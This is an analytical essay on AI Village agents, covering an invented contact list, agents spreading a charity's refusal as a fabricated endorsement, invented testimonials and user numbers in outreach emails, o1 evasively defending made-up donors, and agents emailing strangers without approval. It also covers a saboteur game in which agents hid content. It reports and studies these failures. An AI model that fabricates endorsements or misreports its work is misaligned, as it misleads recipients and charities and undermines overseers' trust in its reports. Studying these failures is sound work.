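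The event went ahead anyway. AI Digest's recap gives the attendance as 23, and the goal page gives it as about 25. Schiavo, who read the story aloud to the audience, writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. The recap's figure is the most exact, and the others are compatible with it. It is far short of 100 but close to Gemini's prediction on the day that 21% of 100 people would turn up.

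Nobody can say how many more people would have come if the agents had spent those days on publicity. For part of that week, people who wanted to sign up also could not open the form. More tweets would not necessarily have enlarged the audience, since by Schiavo's account it was mostly people Schiavo already knew, including a fiancé and a boss, and others interested in AI safety, though one person said they had flown in from Austin, Texas.

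The agents did much better with the few real contacts they had. They still needed someone to host the event in the park, so Opus 4 emailed two people from the real sign-up list, and both said yes. By then Sonnet had asked on Twitter for a host, and Schiavo had answered.

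## Why other agents accept a false claim

All four agents came to believe in a contact list that o3 had made up. Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement, which means going along with what another says without checking it, but this describes the agents' behaviour without explaining it. An agent might go along because its training has made it agreeable, because it defers to whoever seems to own the task, because it finds checking too slow, or because it has no reason to think a colleague is wrong. The Village's record can provide some evidence on each of these causes, and controlled experiments can test some of them better.

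### What the delegation figures measure

AI Digest counts how often each agent asks another to do something, and how often the other agent agrees and follows through. At first sight, its figures for o3 strongly support sycophancy as an explanation. Other agents agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and followed through on 71%. o3 agreed to all 51 requests it received.

But o3 was not unusual. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* and AI Digest's page on Claude 3.7 Sonnet give comparable figures:

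| Agent | Requests it made | Others agreed | Others followed through | Requests it received | It agreed | It followed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 192 | 96% | 71% | 51 | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 97% | 86% | 450 | 96% | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 100% | 79% | 116 | 99% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 100% | 93% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Other agents agreed to o3's requests about as often as they agreed to anyone's, and they carried out a smaller share of them, which suggests that they didn't trust o3 more than they trusted other agents. With this many requests, chance alone would rarely produce the 15-point gap in follow-through between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the two agents had different colleagues, since most of the models in Gemini's chart arrived after o3 had left. Some of o3's requests may also have been impossible, such as requests to fetch files that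 didn't exist.

o3 gave instructions unusually often. It made about one request every 2.7 active hours, while Sonnet made one every 33. Only o4-mini had a higher rate, but it was in the Village for just three hours and made about one request. o3 wasn't especially talkative. It sent 14 messages an hour, against 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 for GPT-4.1 over the same period. Its influence seems to have come from telling colleagues who said yes to nearly everybody what to do.

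An agent can agree to a request without believing the claim behind it. The request "Please look up the mailing list" assumes that a list exists. An agent could agree, look, and report that there was no list, which would have ended the episode on the first day. An agent can also believe that a list has 93 names on it without anyone asking it to do anything.

An agent may agree to an instruction and still not follow it. AI Digest reports that in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra repeatedly ordered Gemini 2.5 Pro to stop interfering in a shared project. Each time, Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction", but it then acted on a publish command meant for another agent.

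The figures therefore measure how cooperative the agents are in conversation. To measure gullibility, AI Digest would have to separate requests based on true claims from those based on false ones. If agents agreed to 96% of both, their agreement would not depend on whether the claim was true. False reports of finished work would also inflate the follow-through figures if AI Digest based those figures on what agents reported in the chat.

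### Deference to the agent in charge

o3 had set up much of what the group used in its early months, including the donation tracker and several Google Forms. When one agent has made a file and the others can't see its screen, it is usually sensible to ask that agent about the file and believe the answer. This kind of deference doesn't require any wish to please.

Deferring to an agent as the owner of a file makes sense only if the agent really has the file. The other agents had only o3's word that the contact list existed and that o3 had access to it. Those who deferred to o3 as the owner had already assumed that the list existed.

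Agents defer even more completely to the organisers. Gemini 3 Pro compiled an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue of bugs it thought it had found in its tools. An organiser told it that most of them were its own mistakes, and that Gemini models were "particularly prone" to mistaking their own errors for bugs. According to AI Digest, Gemini 3 Pro immediately retracted everything and apologised to the team. The organiser was probably right, but had said only that most of the bugs were mistakes, so Gemini 3 Pro may have withdrawn some real ones without retesting them.

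### The cost of checking

Checking a claim was slow for the agents of 2025. o3 averaged 130 computer actions an hour and Sonnet 120, or about one every 30 seconds. If opening and reading a document took ten actions, an agent would save about five minutes by accepting a claim without checking it.

No agent could have checked everything when each check took that long. At their average rates up to late November 2025, the other three agents in the contact-list episode would together have sent Sonnet about 66 messages an hour. Even if only one in ten contained a claim worth checking, the checks would have taken more than half of Sonnet's time.

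But an agent can choose what to check. Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list, so a five-minute check would have saved time on average if the chance that o3 was wrong exceeded about 1%. Sonnet couldn't know in advance how much time the list would waste, but it knew that the group was about to base its publicity on it. The agents later spent far longer searching than a check would have taken. The slow interface helps to explain why nobody checked at first, but not why agents still believed o3 after days of failed searches.

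The easiest way to check a claim is to send one message to the agent that made it, but this fails when that agent is inventing things. During the charity goal of April 2025, an organiser asked o1 about the "major donors" it had mentioned. According to AI Digest's *o1*, the agent responded by inventing three philanthropists and a family foundation. When the questions continued, o1 replied that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities". Anyone who took this for discretion would have become more confident that the donors existed.

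### Gemini's broken interfaces

A check can also go wrong and support the false claim. For two weeks in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced that faulty software had trapped it, when it was actually misclicking. It published an appeal titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Tekofsky reports that its claims of broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers.

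These claims were easier to believe than o3's list because the other agents all had experiences that seemed to confirm them. All the agents misclicked, and during a week of self-chosen projects in October 2025 they constantly fought what they took for platform bugs. AI Digest's summary attributes most of these to the agents' own mistakes. An agent that tested Gemini's theory by clicking a button might well miss it and conclude that Gemini was right.

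The same fact makes it hard to say how far the belief spread from Gemini, because other agents could have reached it on their own. When the agents gave one another "therapy" that autumn, o3 listed among its faults a habit of blaming "external bugs" before questioning its own approach. It asked colleagues to respond with "can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?" That question is useful when agents have separate computers, as long as the second agent doesn't make the same mistake. Tekofsky gives no count of the agents that changed their minds because of Gemini, so its influence is plausible but the extent is unknown.

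Gemini's theory grew in 2026. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini logged "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary working through the system. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, also from AI Village, reports that Gemini complained its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of its peers. If only Gemini's machine is under attack, another agent's working computer no longer counts as evidence against the theory.

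This time the other agents didn't accept the claim. The organisers asked them to help Gemini and let them take over its computer on request. On 22 June 2026, evidently during the same episode, GPT-5.4 tested the network directly and found that a download page loaded normally, though Gemini believed it was blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 looked at the "blocked" connections on Gemini's screen and recognised ordinary firewall behaviour. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents told Gemini gently but clearly that it was not under siege.

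So agents don't accept everything a colleague says. These agents were newer models, and they could test the claim by typing a command. The organisers had also presented Gemini as a colleague in need of help, which gave the others a reason to treat its claim as a sign that something was wrong with it. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

### The vote against GPT-5

The 2025 agents had little reason to expect a colleague to be wrong. Most messages in a working group are true or close enough, and an agent that doubted all of them would get nothing done. In early 2026, AI Digest ran a game and told every agent in the rules to expect deception, so these agents did have a reason to doubt each other.

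AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes twelve agents building a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip recognisable references to eggs ("easter eggs") into the game without being caught. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote a suspect out until the next day.

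GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and was rather quiet, which made the others wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 said it had found the pattern "EGG" in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent accepted this, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 apologised, though it was never a saboteur during the game.

Both parts of the case against GPT-5 were weak. The agents rolled a six-sided die for their roles again every morning, so silence on the first day was not evidence of GPT-5's role on the second. Its chance of being a saboteur was one in six, the same as anyone's. The white-space pattern could have raised that chance only if such patterns were more common in saboteurs' scripts than in innocent agents' scripts, and someone who looks hard enough for letters in blank space will find them in either.

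This case is a useful test of the other explanations. The agents could easily have checked the claim, since the evidence was a text file that they could inspect and compare with other scripts. If they were deferring to the script's owner, they should have sided with GPT-5, which had written it. They had good reason to expect deception, but they suspected the accused, GPT-5, and accepted the evidence of its accuser, DeepSeek. They could just as well have asked whether DeepSeek was a saboteur trying to get rid of an innocent colleague.

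Sycophantic agreement fits this better than the alternatives do, but the game's rules also gave agents reasons to vote with the majority while privately doubting the evidence, and some could have done so. If the group voted out an innocent agent, it lost one worker for one day, while an agent who defended a suspect might draw suspicion. Any real saboteur also had a reason to vote against somebody else.

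The agents also voted unanimously when they were right. Gemini 3 Pro's memory file for 6 March 2026 records a unanimous vote to eliminate the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which admitted planting a cockatrice, a mythical creature that hatches from an egg. The group voted unanimously against both a guilty agent and an innocent one, so a unanimous vote was not evidence of guilt.

### Experiments with false colleagues

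Several causes usually act at once in the Village, but an experiment can remove some of them. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents can persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. They call this the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

The researchers took 4,838 multiple-choice questions and had a language model pick the most plausible wrong answer to each. They tested each of 13 models first on its own and then in a conversation with agents that all argued for the wrong answer. In one version, these agents had no particular roles and agreed with one another, offering false evidence. In another, five agents had scripted roles. One proposed the wrong answer, another invented details, a third claimed a consensus, a fourth posed as an expert, and the last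 expressed doubts before giving in.

The main measure is the share of a model's originally correct answers that turned wrong after the conversation. The researchers also had models summarise the conversation and then answer again with only the summary, which resembles an agent returning to its memory file. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Wrong when alone | Right answers lost: plain group | Right answers lost: plain group, after summary | Right answers lost: scripted roles |
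|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 49.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |

The models had already answered correctly, and they had no slow interface to use and no task owner to defer to. They still abandoned a good part of their correct answers. So neither a slow check nor an owner's authority is necessary for a model to accept a false claim. The experiment doesn't show that the models changed their answers to please, however, because the false colleagues supplied arguments as well as agreement, and a model might have found the invented evidence convincing.

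Group size mattered less than one might expect. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss in the plain group rose from about 37% with one agent to roughly 56% with seven, then levelled off. If these counts refer to the false colleagues, a single one caused about two thirds of the loss seen with seven. That matches the Village, where o3 didn't need another agent to back up its claim. With scripted roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then fell, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues think that such a well-coordinated crowd made the models suspicious.

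Instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and to justify any change, its loss in the plain group fell from 46.0% to 17.8%, so the model could resist but didn't do so by default.

Training a model to resist false claims can also make it reject true ones. After a Llama model was trained only on examples of resisting false claims, the share of right answers it abandoned when colleagues were scripted to mislead it fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But it also abandoned 38.5% of its right answers when every colleague was telling the truth. Adding examples of useful help cut that figure to 1.1%, while the share lost to false colleagues rose only slightly, to 21.5%. An agent in the Village faces the same trade-off between resisting false claims and accepting true ones whenever it reads the chat.

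Some of the study's other figures contradict each other. After scripted roles and a summary, GPT-5 reportedly lost 1.67% of its correct answers. It got 17.6% wrong when alone, so its error rate should be at most 19%, but the reported rate is 39.3%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o in that condition have the same problem, so the plain group is a safer guide to what survives a summary.

The experiment's questions also had answers that the models could know from training, whereas Sonnet couldn't have known from training whether o3 had a mailing list. An agent would presumably accept a claim at least as readily when it has no knowledge of its own to check it against, but the experiment didn't test that.

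### A formula for adopting claims

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, treats false claims as something that spreads through a network. The model gives the probability that agent *i* adopts a claim made by agent *j* in a given round. In simplified notation:

$$P(\text{adopt}) = \sigma(w_1 C - w_2 D + w_3 S)$$

Here *C* is agent *j*'s confidence in the claim, *D* is how much the two agents disagree, *S* is the influence from their positions in the network, and the three *w* values are weights. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Confidence and influence raise the probability of adoption, and disagreement lowers it.

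Jamshidi gives no values for the weights, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose every weight is 2 and the influence is 0.5. If *j* is very confident (0.9) and the two agents hardly disagree (0.1), the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.6, and the probability is 93%. If *j* is just as confident but they disagree strongly (0.9), the probability is 73%. If they hardly disagree but *j* has low confidence (0.3), it is 80%.

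The formula has no term for whether the claim is true or whether *i* has checked it. It fits the contact list episode well, because o3 was confident and gave many instructions, and its colleagues had no opinion about the list to conflict with o3's. But one can make almost any episode fit by choosing the weights afterwards.

A more serious problem with reading the formula as an explanation is that, in Jamshidi's published algorithm, it determines whether *j*'s message enters *i*'s prompt at all. The researcher built it in as a delivery rule rather than deriving it from watching models decide what to believe. The Village has no such filter, because every chat message in a room reaches every agent there.

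In Jamshidi's experiments, six agents (two each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds. Jamshidi divided the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a ratio above 1 means false claims became more common. Without interference, the ratio was 0.94 in one set of results and 1.00 in another. It was 1.28 when one agent injected false claims in the first round, and 1.45 when the component that verified claims was biased towards accepting false ones.

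The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. With one agent injecting falsehoods, the rate reportedly rose from 0.082 in the first round to 0.146 in the fifth, which is a ratio of 1.78, not 1.28. The other attacks show similar mismatches.

The ratio also depended on how the agents were connected. Under attack, it was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when each could read all the others, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents passed messages to the rest. A Village chat room is closest to the second arrangement. The ratio also rose with group size, from 1.18 with three agents to 1.61 with twelve.

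### Revising a text and acting on a report

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), another study with the same first author, seems to point the other way. The first model in a chain wrote a text on a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, and each later model revised it with all the earlier versions in view. Across 250 chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

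Part of that fall comes from the order of the models. Judging from the published averages, the three-agent chains always began with GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, and ended with Llama 3 70B, which had the best. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 to 0.338. The two worst results came from chains that ended with GPT-5.3, but even these were better than the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it wrote first, so revision seems to help regardless of which model comes last.

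The researchers also tracked individual claims across versions. Revisers corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%. They deleted 11.4%, which lowers the hallucination score but can also remove useful content. About 21% of the claims survived as errors and 7% got worse. If the two steps were independent, around 8% of the errors would pass through both without being weakened. So the average can improve while a few errors survive, and in the Village one surviving error was enough to occupy the whole group.

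The main difference between Jamshidi's two studies is that falsehoods were deliberately introduced in the network study. Without them, false claims didn't grow there either, so the opposite results are compatible. The difference between revising a text and acting on a colleague's report doesn't explain the results, because agents didn't have to act on a report in either study. Both studies used public facts that the models could compare with their own knowledge. Models that are all trying to answer correctly tend to remove some of one another's errors, but a confident false source or a bad verifier can overwhelm this correction. o3 was probably sincere, but to its colleagues it would have looked much like the agent that injected false claims in the network study.

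The difference in task helps explain why the encouraging result from the revision chains doesn't carry over to the Village. A reviser's job is to find fault with a text, and it can judge a sentence about photosynthesis from what it learned in training. An agent that hears about a colleague's mailing list or a charity's endorsement has to look outside the conversation to check that it's real. But its job is to move on to the next step, which can produce something that looks like evidence, as Sonnet's empty file did. Doubting a claim also makes more work for the agent. A reviser can delete a questionable sentence and still hand in a good text, but an agent that gives up on the mailing list has to find 93 guests some other way.

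## How a charity's refusal became an endorsement

Unlike o3's contact list, the false endorsement that the agents spread in October 2025 had a real source to compare it with. Heifer International, an American charity that gives livestock and training to poor farmers, had turned the agents down in two emails. Within days, the agents were telling other charities that Heifer had adopted their tool.

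### The two refusals

From 20 to 31 October (Days 202 to 213) the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a benefits screener, a web page that helps people see which government programmes they qualify for. The screener worked and covered six countries and more than 15 programmes, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). The agents planned to promote their work on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them. On 28 October Gemini 2.5 Pro called for a switch to email, and by the end of the day the group had written to more than 50 organisations.

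Only Heifer gave the agents a real answer. Tekofsky reports that two of its representatives wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that both refused explicitly. Opus understood its email as a refusal. The representative who wrote to Sonnet said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. But Sonnet reasoned that Heifer had "engaged with our outreach" and that this showed "they read and reviewed our tool".

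The reply doesn't support that. A charity can turn down an unsolicited request without opening the link, and at least one of the two answers came within a day. Opus had also password-protected the screener, so nobody at Heifer could have tried it unless the email included the password.

Sonnet's reading also appeared in AI Digest's account of the goal, which was written by another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That copy counted one refusal instead of two and added that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". It may have taken this reading from the agents' chat, or the same model may have made the same mistake twice.

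### The versions

Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. These are the versions Tekofsky describes:

| Author | Version | What the author had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning | Heifer declined, but read and reviewed the tool | Its own refusal from Heifer |
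| Sonnet 4.5, to the other agents | Heifer declined, but "validated" the tool | The same |
| Sonnet 4.5, by email | Heifer finds the tool "valuable" | The same |
| Sonnet 4.5, to the charity GiveDirectly | Heifer tested how fast the tool loads | The same, and evidently a speed test by o3 |
| Sonnet 4.5, by email | Heifer's Senior Director tested the tool | Its own refusal |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, by email | Heifer has fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities are joining | Sonnet 4.5's message |
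| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by email | Heifer has adopted the tool and "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" | Sonnet 4.5's message |
| Opus 4.1, in early emails | A mixture of the refusal and the "social proof" | Its own refusal and Sonnet 4.5's message |
| Opus 4.1, in later emails | Heifer "validated and deploying globally" | The same |

Tekofsky groups the emails by author and doesn't date them. Opus's claims did grow over time, but Haiku's claim that Heifer had adopted the tool may have come before or after Sonnet raised its tester's title to Senior Director. So the order of the rows doesn't prove that each author built on the one above.

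The agents probably wrote most of these emails in about eight hours of running time. They found the refusal on 29 October, when the Village was running four hours a day, and they spent 31 October on two missing spaces in a configuration file.

At least one of the embellishments began as a true statement about someone else. o3 had tested the loading speed, and Sonnet credited Heifer with the test. An agent that believes Heifer reviewed the tool and knows that someone timed it can easily conclude that Heifer did the timing. No similar true statement has been found behind the mention of the addiction programmes.

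Sonnet 4.5 told its colleagues about the refusal. Its report used both "declined" and "validated", so Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet could have noticed that the two words didn't fit together and asked to see Heifer's email. Instead, they kept only the part that was useful for promotion.

Tekofsky writes that 3.7 Sonnet made up roughly the same things as Haiku "independently", but the two may have had a common source. Links to shared documents kept breaking during the campaign, so the agents pasted email templates into the chat. A single template that mentioned adoption would have put the claim into both agents' emails. Finding the first mention of Heifer adopting the tool in the chat log would help settle this.

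### Opus 4.1's two notes

Opus 4.1's behavior is the hardest to explain, because it had received a refusal and understood it. Tekofsky found that the only relevant content in its memory file was a note of that refusal and Sonnet's "social proof" claim. The file was part of every prompt, so the refusal was in Opus's context each time it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool. AI Digest found no stated intention to exaggerate in Opus's chain of thought. Tekofsky thinks the most obvious explanation is "doublethink", George Orwell's word for holding two contradictory beliefs at once, in this case without noticing.

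But the two notes don't quite contradict each other, since a charity can refuse to work with someone and still think well of their product. Heifer had also sent two replies, so Opus could have thought one representative was more encouraging than the other. As Tekofsky points out, Opus had no reason to expect Sonnet to be wrong. Opus's early emails, which mixed the refusal with the praise, look like an attempt to reconcile the two notes.

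Opus may also have confused its own correspondence with Sonnet's. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Village's Claude models as bad at telling each other apart. In late November, for example, Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village, apparently imitating Claude Opus 4.5, although Haiku had been there for five weeks. An agent with this weakness might read a note about Sonnet's exchange with Heifer as an update on its own. The LessWrong post isn't about the Heifer emails, so this is only a possibility.

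None of these explanations, including doublethink, accounts for the change from "validated" to "deploying globally". An agent that believed both notes would write that Heifer had turned the tool down and also liked it. Neither note mentioned deployment, so Opus either took that claim from another agent or added it. The notes can explain why Opus thought it could cite Heifer at all, but not why the claim kept getting stronger.

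A simpler explanation is that Opus did not consult its notes on this point when it wrote the emails. Promotional emails usually mention satisfied users, and a model trained on many of them will tend to add some. If prompts in 2025 already included an agent's latest actions, as they did in 2026, Opus could see the emails it had just typed and could have reused a phrase from one in the next.

To test whether Opus was building on its own emails, researchers could check whether its claims got stronger within a session and weakened when a new session began with only the memory file. They could also give the memory file to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether Heifer accepted the tool. If the copy said yes, it would have misread the file. If it said no but then cited Heifer as a user when asked for a promotional email, it would be doing what Tekofsky calls doublethink.

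### The puzzle-game emails

On 3 November AI Digest gave the agents their next goal, which was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They built a version of Connections, the *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups. From 10 to 14 November they emailed games journalists, podcast hosts, schools and healthcare organisations to promote it.

This time no colleague had supplied a false endorsement, and most of the Claudes were accurate at first. Tekofsky estimates that they started departing from the facts after about five to ten emails. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, which began by telling the games channel Wanderbots that it had been following the channel "for years", though it had joined the Village only six weeks earlier.

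Haiku then claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus wrote that "many teachers are already using it as a daily warm-up activity". Claude 3.7 Sonnet added fictional testimonials to the made-up user numbers. The game had about 25 visitors by the end of 14 November, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*.

So the Claudes could invent endorsements without a colleague's help, and they probably did much of the exaggerating in the Heifer emails on their own too. As far as Tekofsky reports it, Sonnet 4.5's message contained nothing about adoption, addiction recovery or a global deployment.

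The message did supply the charity's name. Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet are not known to have heard from Heifer themselves, and without Sonnet 4.5 they would have had little reason to pick it from more than 50 organisations. In the puzzle emails, the agents invented different users, such as hospitals for Haiku and teachers for Opus, but in the poverty emails all four Claudes named the same real charity. That is worse for the charity and also more convincing, because a recipient who heard from two agents would find that their stories matched.

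A weakness of this comparison is that the same agents ran both campaigns, one after the other, and their memory files carried over. By November they had already written dozens of emails that cited Heifer as a supporter. They may have learned from their notes to write to strangers this way, so the puzzle emails may partly have been an after-effect of the Heifer episode. They also still shared a chat, where the others could pick up one agent's imaginary hospital.

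The emails of 28 October would make a better baseline, because the agents wrote them before they had found any answer from Heifer. If the four Claudes sent most of the 50 or so emails, each sent around ten, which is enough for the drift to begin. If those emails include invented supporters, the Claudes didn't need Sonnet 4.5's message to start making things up. If the emails are accurate, the message mattered more than the puzzle game suggests. Tekofsky's examples from the poverty goal come from after the refusal, so they can't show which is true.

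It is also unclear why the drift takes several emails to start. The agents may build on their own earlier wording, or they may try harder as their emails go unanswered. On 29 October, after getting hardly any replies, the agents sent follow-ups that combined "TODAY ONLY" deadlines with the claim about Heifer.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The four Claudes averaged about 75 emails each over the two goals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each, and o3 sent no outreach emails. GPT-5 also misrepresented Heifer and made up endorsements. Tekofsky thinks GPT-5 might have gone as far as the Claudes if it had written dozens more emails. Gemini's seven emails were truthful, and Tekofsky suggests Gemini may be the most reliable model in the Village, at least in what it says about the world.

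Seven emails are a small sample. An agent that put a falsehood in one email out of five would still have a 21% chance of writing seven in a row with no falsehoods. Most of the Claudes were also still accurate, or only starting to drift from the facts, at that point in the puzzle campaign.

Gemini also had little opportunity to repeat the Heifer claim. According to AI Digest, its screen froze on 28 October and it was still locked out of its email two days later. It therefore probably wrote most or all of its seven emails for the puzzle game. GPT-5's emails are more informative because they show that a model from another company could make the same kind of false claim without writing dozens of emails.

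### How many emails arrived

Tekofsky estimates that the Claudes tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them with false content. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 50, between 10% and 17% got through.

The machine-written summaries give different figures, with 60 to 70 emails or more for the poverty campaign and 120 to 150 for the puzzle campaign, or roughly 180 to 220 in total. Tekofsky's total is the better one to use because it comes from the staff, though AI Digest hasn't published a breakdown.

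The counts of delivered emails are harder to reconcile. During the puzzle campaign, the agents calculated that all 60 of Haiku's emails to healthcare addresses had arrived, and that only 6 of the 29 Opus sent to technology and games addresses had bounced. That would make 83 deliveries from two agents in a week, more than the "few dozen" Tekofsky gives for all four Claudes over both goals.

The agents were probably counting every email that didn't bounce as delivered, but mail servers sometimes discard a message to a non-existent address without telling the sender. Haiku's addresses followed a formula, "wellness@" plus the organisation's domain, which suggests Haiku guessed them. The agents took the lack of bounces as proof that the formula worked.

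People may well have read some of the emails. The agents attributed 45% to 57% of the game's traffic to email, which would be 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors. But they were debugging their own tracking links that week, so some of those visitors could have been the agents themselves.

### The ban on unsolicited email

AI Digest did not stop the emails when it discovered the false endorsements. Tekofsky's article about the endorsements came out on 21 November, and the agents kept writing to strangers for another five weeks. Their goal over Christmas was to do random acts of kindness, which many of them took to mean sending thank-you emails. Haiku alone sent more than a hundred, according to AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*.

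On Christmas Day Claude Opus 4.5 thanked Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, who responded with a furious public post. The software developer Simon Willison reconstructed the incident from the Village's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), which also quotes Binksmith's reply to the criticism. AI Digest had told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, both in a changed prompt and in a message, evidently on 26 December. Binksmith conceded that they "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty eight weeks earlier. A ban at that point would have prevented nearly all of the 300 emails.

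The email that led to the ban praised Pike for work Pike had really done, and seems to have been accurate. Willison argues that errors are to be expected from agents, and that the real problem was letting them write to people without human review. That fairly describes what happened to Pike, but Heifer had a further complaint, that the agents were using its name to mislead other charities. This would have wronged Heifer even if those charities had asked for the emails. A ban on unsolicited messages limits how many people the agents can mislead, but doesn't make them more truthful with people who write to them first.

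Willison at first thought AI Digest should have shut down the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. So AI Digest had to rely at least partly on instructions, which agents can disregard. In 2026, while planning a workshop for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Haiku emailed the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several sleep scientists without approval, and had to be told to stop.

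## How written memory keeps a false belief alive

Claude Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet's claim of "social proof", and every prompt included them. Chat messages eventually drop out of an agent's prompt, but a memory entry stays until the agent removes it, so a false belief saved to memory can outlast the conversation that produced it.

### How a note loses its source and its doubts

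Suppose one agent writes in the chat that a shared form seems to be broken, because a click on it did nothing. After about 40 actions, the software prompts each of the other agents to note whatever it wants to remember. If one writes only "the form is broken", its note leaves out who reported the problem, the reason and the uncertainty, all of which would help it judge the claim later.

In the next session, the agent finds that note among things it saw for itself, with nothing to mark it as hearsay. If it tells the others that the form is broken, they hear the claim from a second source, without the "seems", and may record it again. The agent that first raised the problem may take this repetition as confirmation.

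Doubt about a claim can disappear before an agent shortens its memory. In the message that opened AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a one-day goal in May, Tekofsky told the agents that they add to their files in every session but rarely have to rewrite them. Claude Opus 4.5 has averaged 3.6 computer sessions an hour. If it ended each one with a note, it decided what to keep about every 17 minutes.

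Agents lose more detail when they shorten their memory files. During the May goal, Opus 4.5 cut its file by 93% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its own by 95%, and the agents set up outside repositories for the details. But Kozobarich finds that Village agents write exhaustive records and then fail to reread them, so a doubt stored in a repository may never appear in a prompt again.

Within a session, agents often notice when something doesn't match what they think they did, and they can check their action logs. Kozobarich writes that after several summaries, an agent may have only a line such as "I verified before reporting", with no record of what it verified. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that it would read its own memory the next day and "act as though the compression is lossless". o3's last memory file opened with an assurance that "all essential facts" had been preserved, a claim o3 could not have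 checked from the file alone.

A false statement in memory is also hard to catch with a written rule, because the statement affects the agent as soon as the agent reads and believes it, while a rule to check sources works only if the agent stops to follow it. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 sent another agent the same feedback twice and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves", since its memory file had already told it to look for its own earlier messages first.

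An agent can also record a correction without recording where it came from. According to AI Village's essay on the two Geminis, Binksmith told Gemini 3 Pro that most of its bugs were its own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had rigorously disproved the bugs itself, and didn't mention Binksmith. Its new belief was correct, but it now had a written reason to trust its own debugging and none to listen to Binksmith next time.

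In another case, an error persisted after it was corrected. During the saboteur game, the agents voted out the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 after a technical failure. An organiser explained the next day that the failure had been real. Kozobarich reports that the agents let their vote stand, and that one of them later recorded that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### Why agreement between files can mislead

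Binksmith explained the lost sign-ups in June 2025 by saying that one agent had hallucinated them and all four agents had recorded them. An agent that compared the four files would have found that they agreed, but together they contained no more evidence than the first agent's statement.

Suppose an agent thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and would expect a colleague to report it three times as often if it were true. One report raises the probability to 75%, and four independent reports raise it to almost 99%. But if the other three agents are only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 75%. To tell these situations apart, the agent has to know where each colleague got the claim, which a short note tends to leave out.

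In May 2026, the agents agreed on a common index format for their outside memory, which made it easier to find one another's notes. A scanner built by Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 118 items in 10 repositories. An index like this helps an agent trace a claim if the items name their sources, but without sources the agent may find more copies of the claim and mistake them for evidence.

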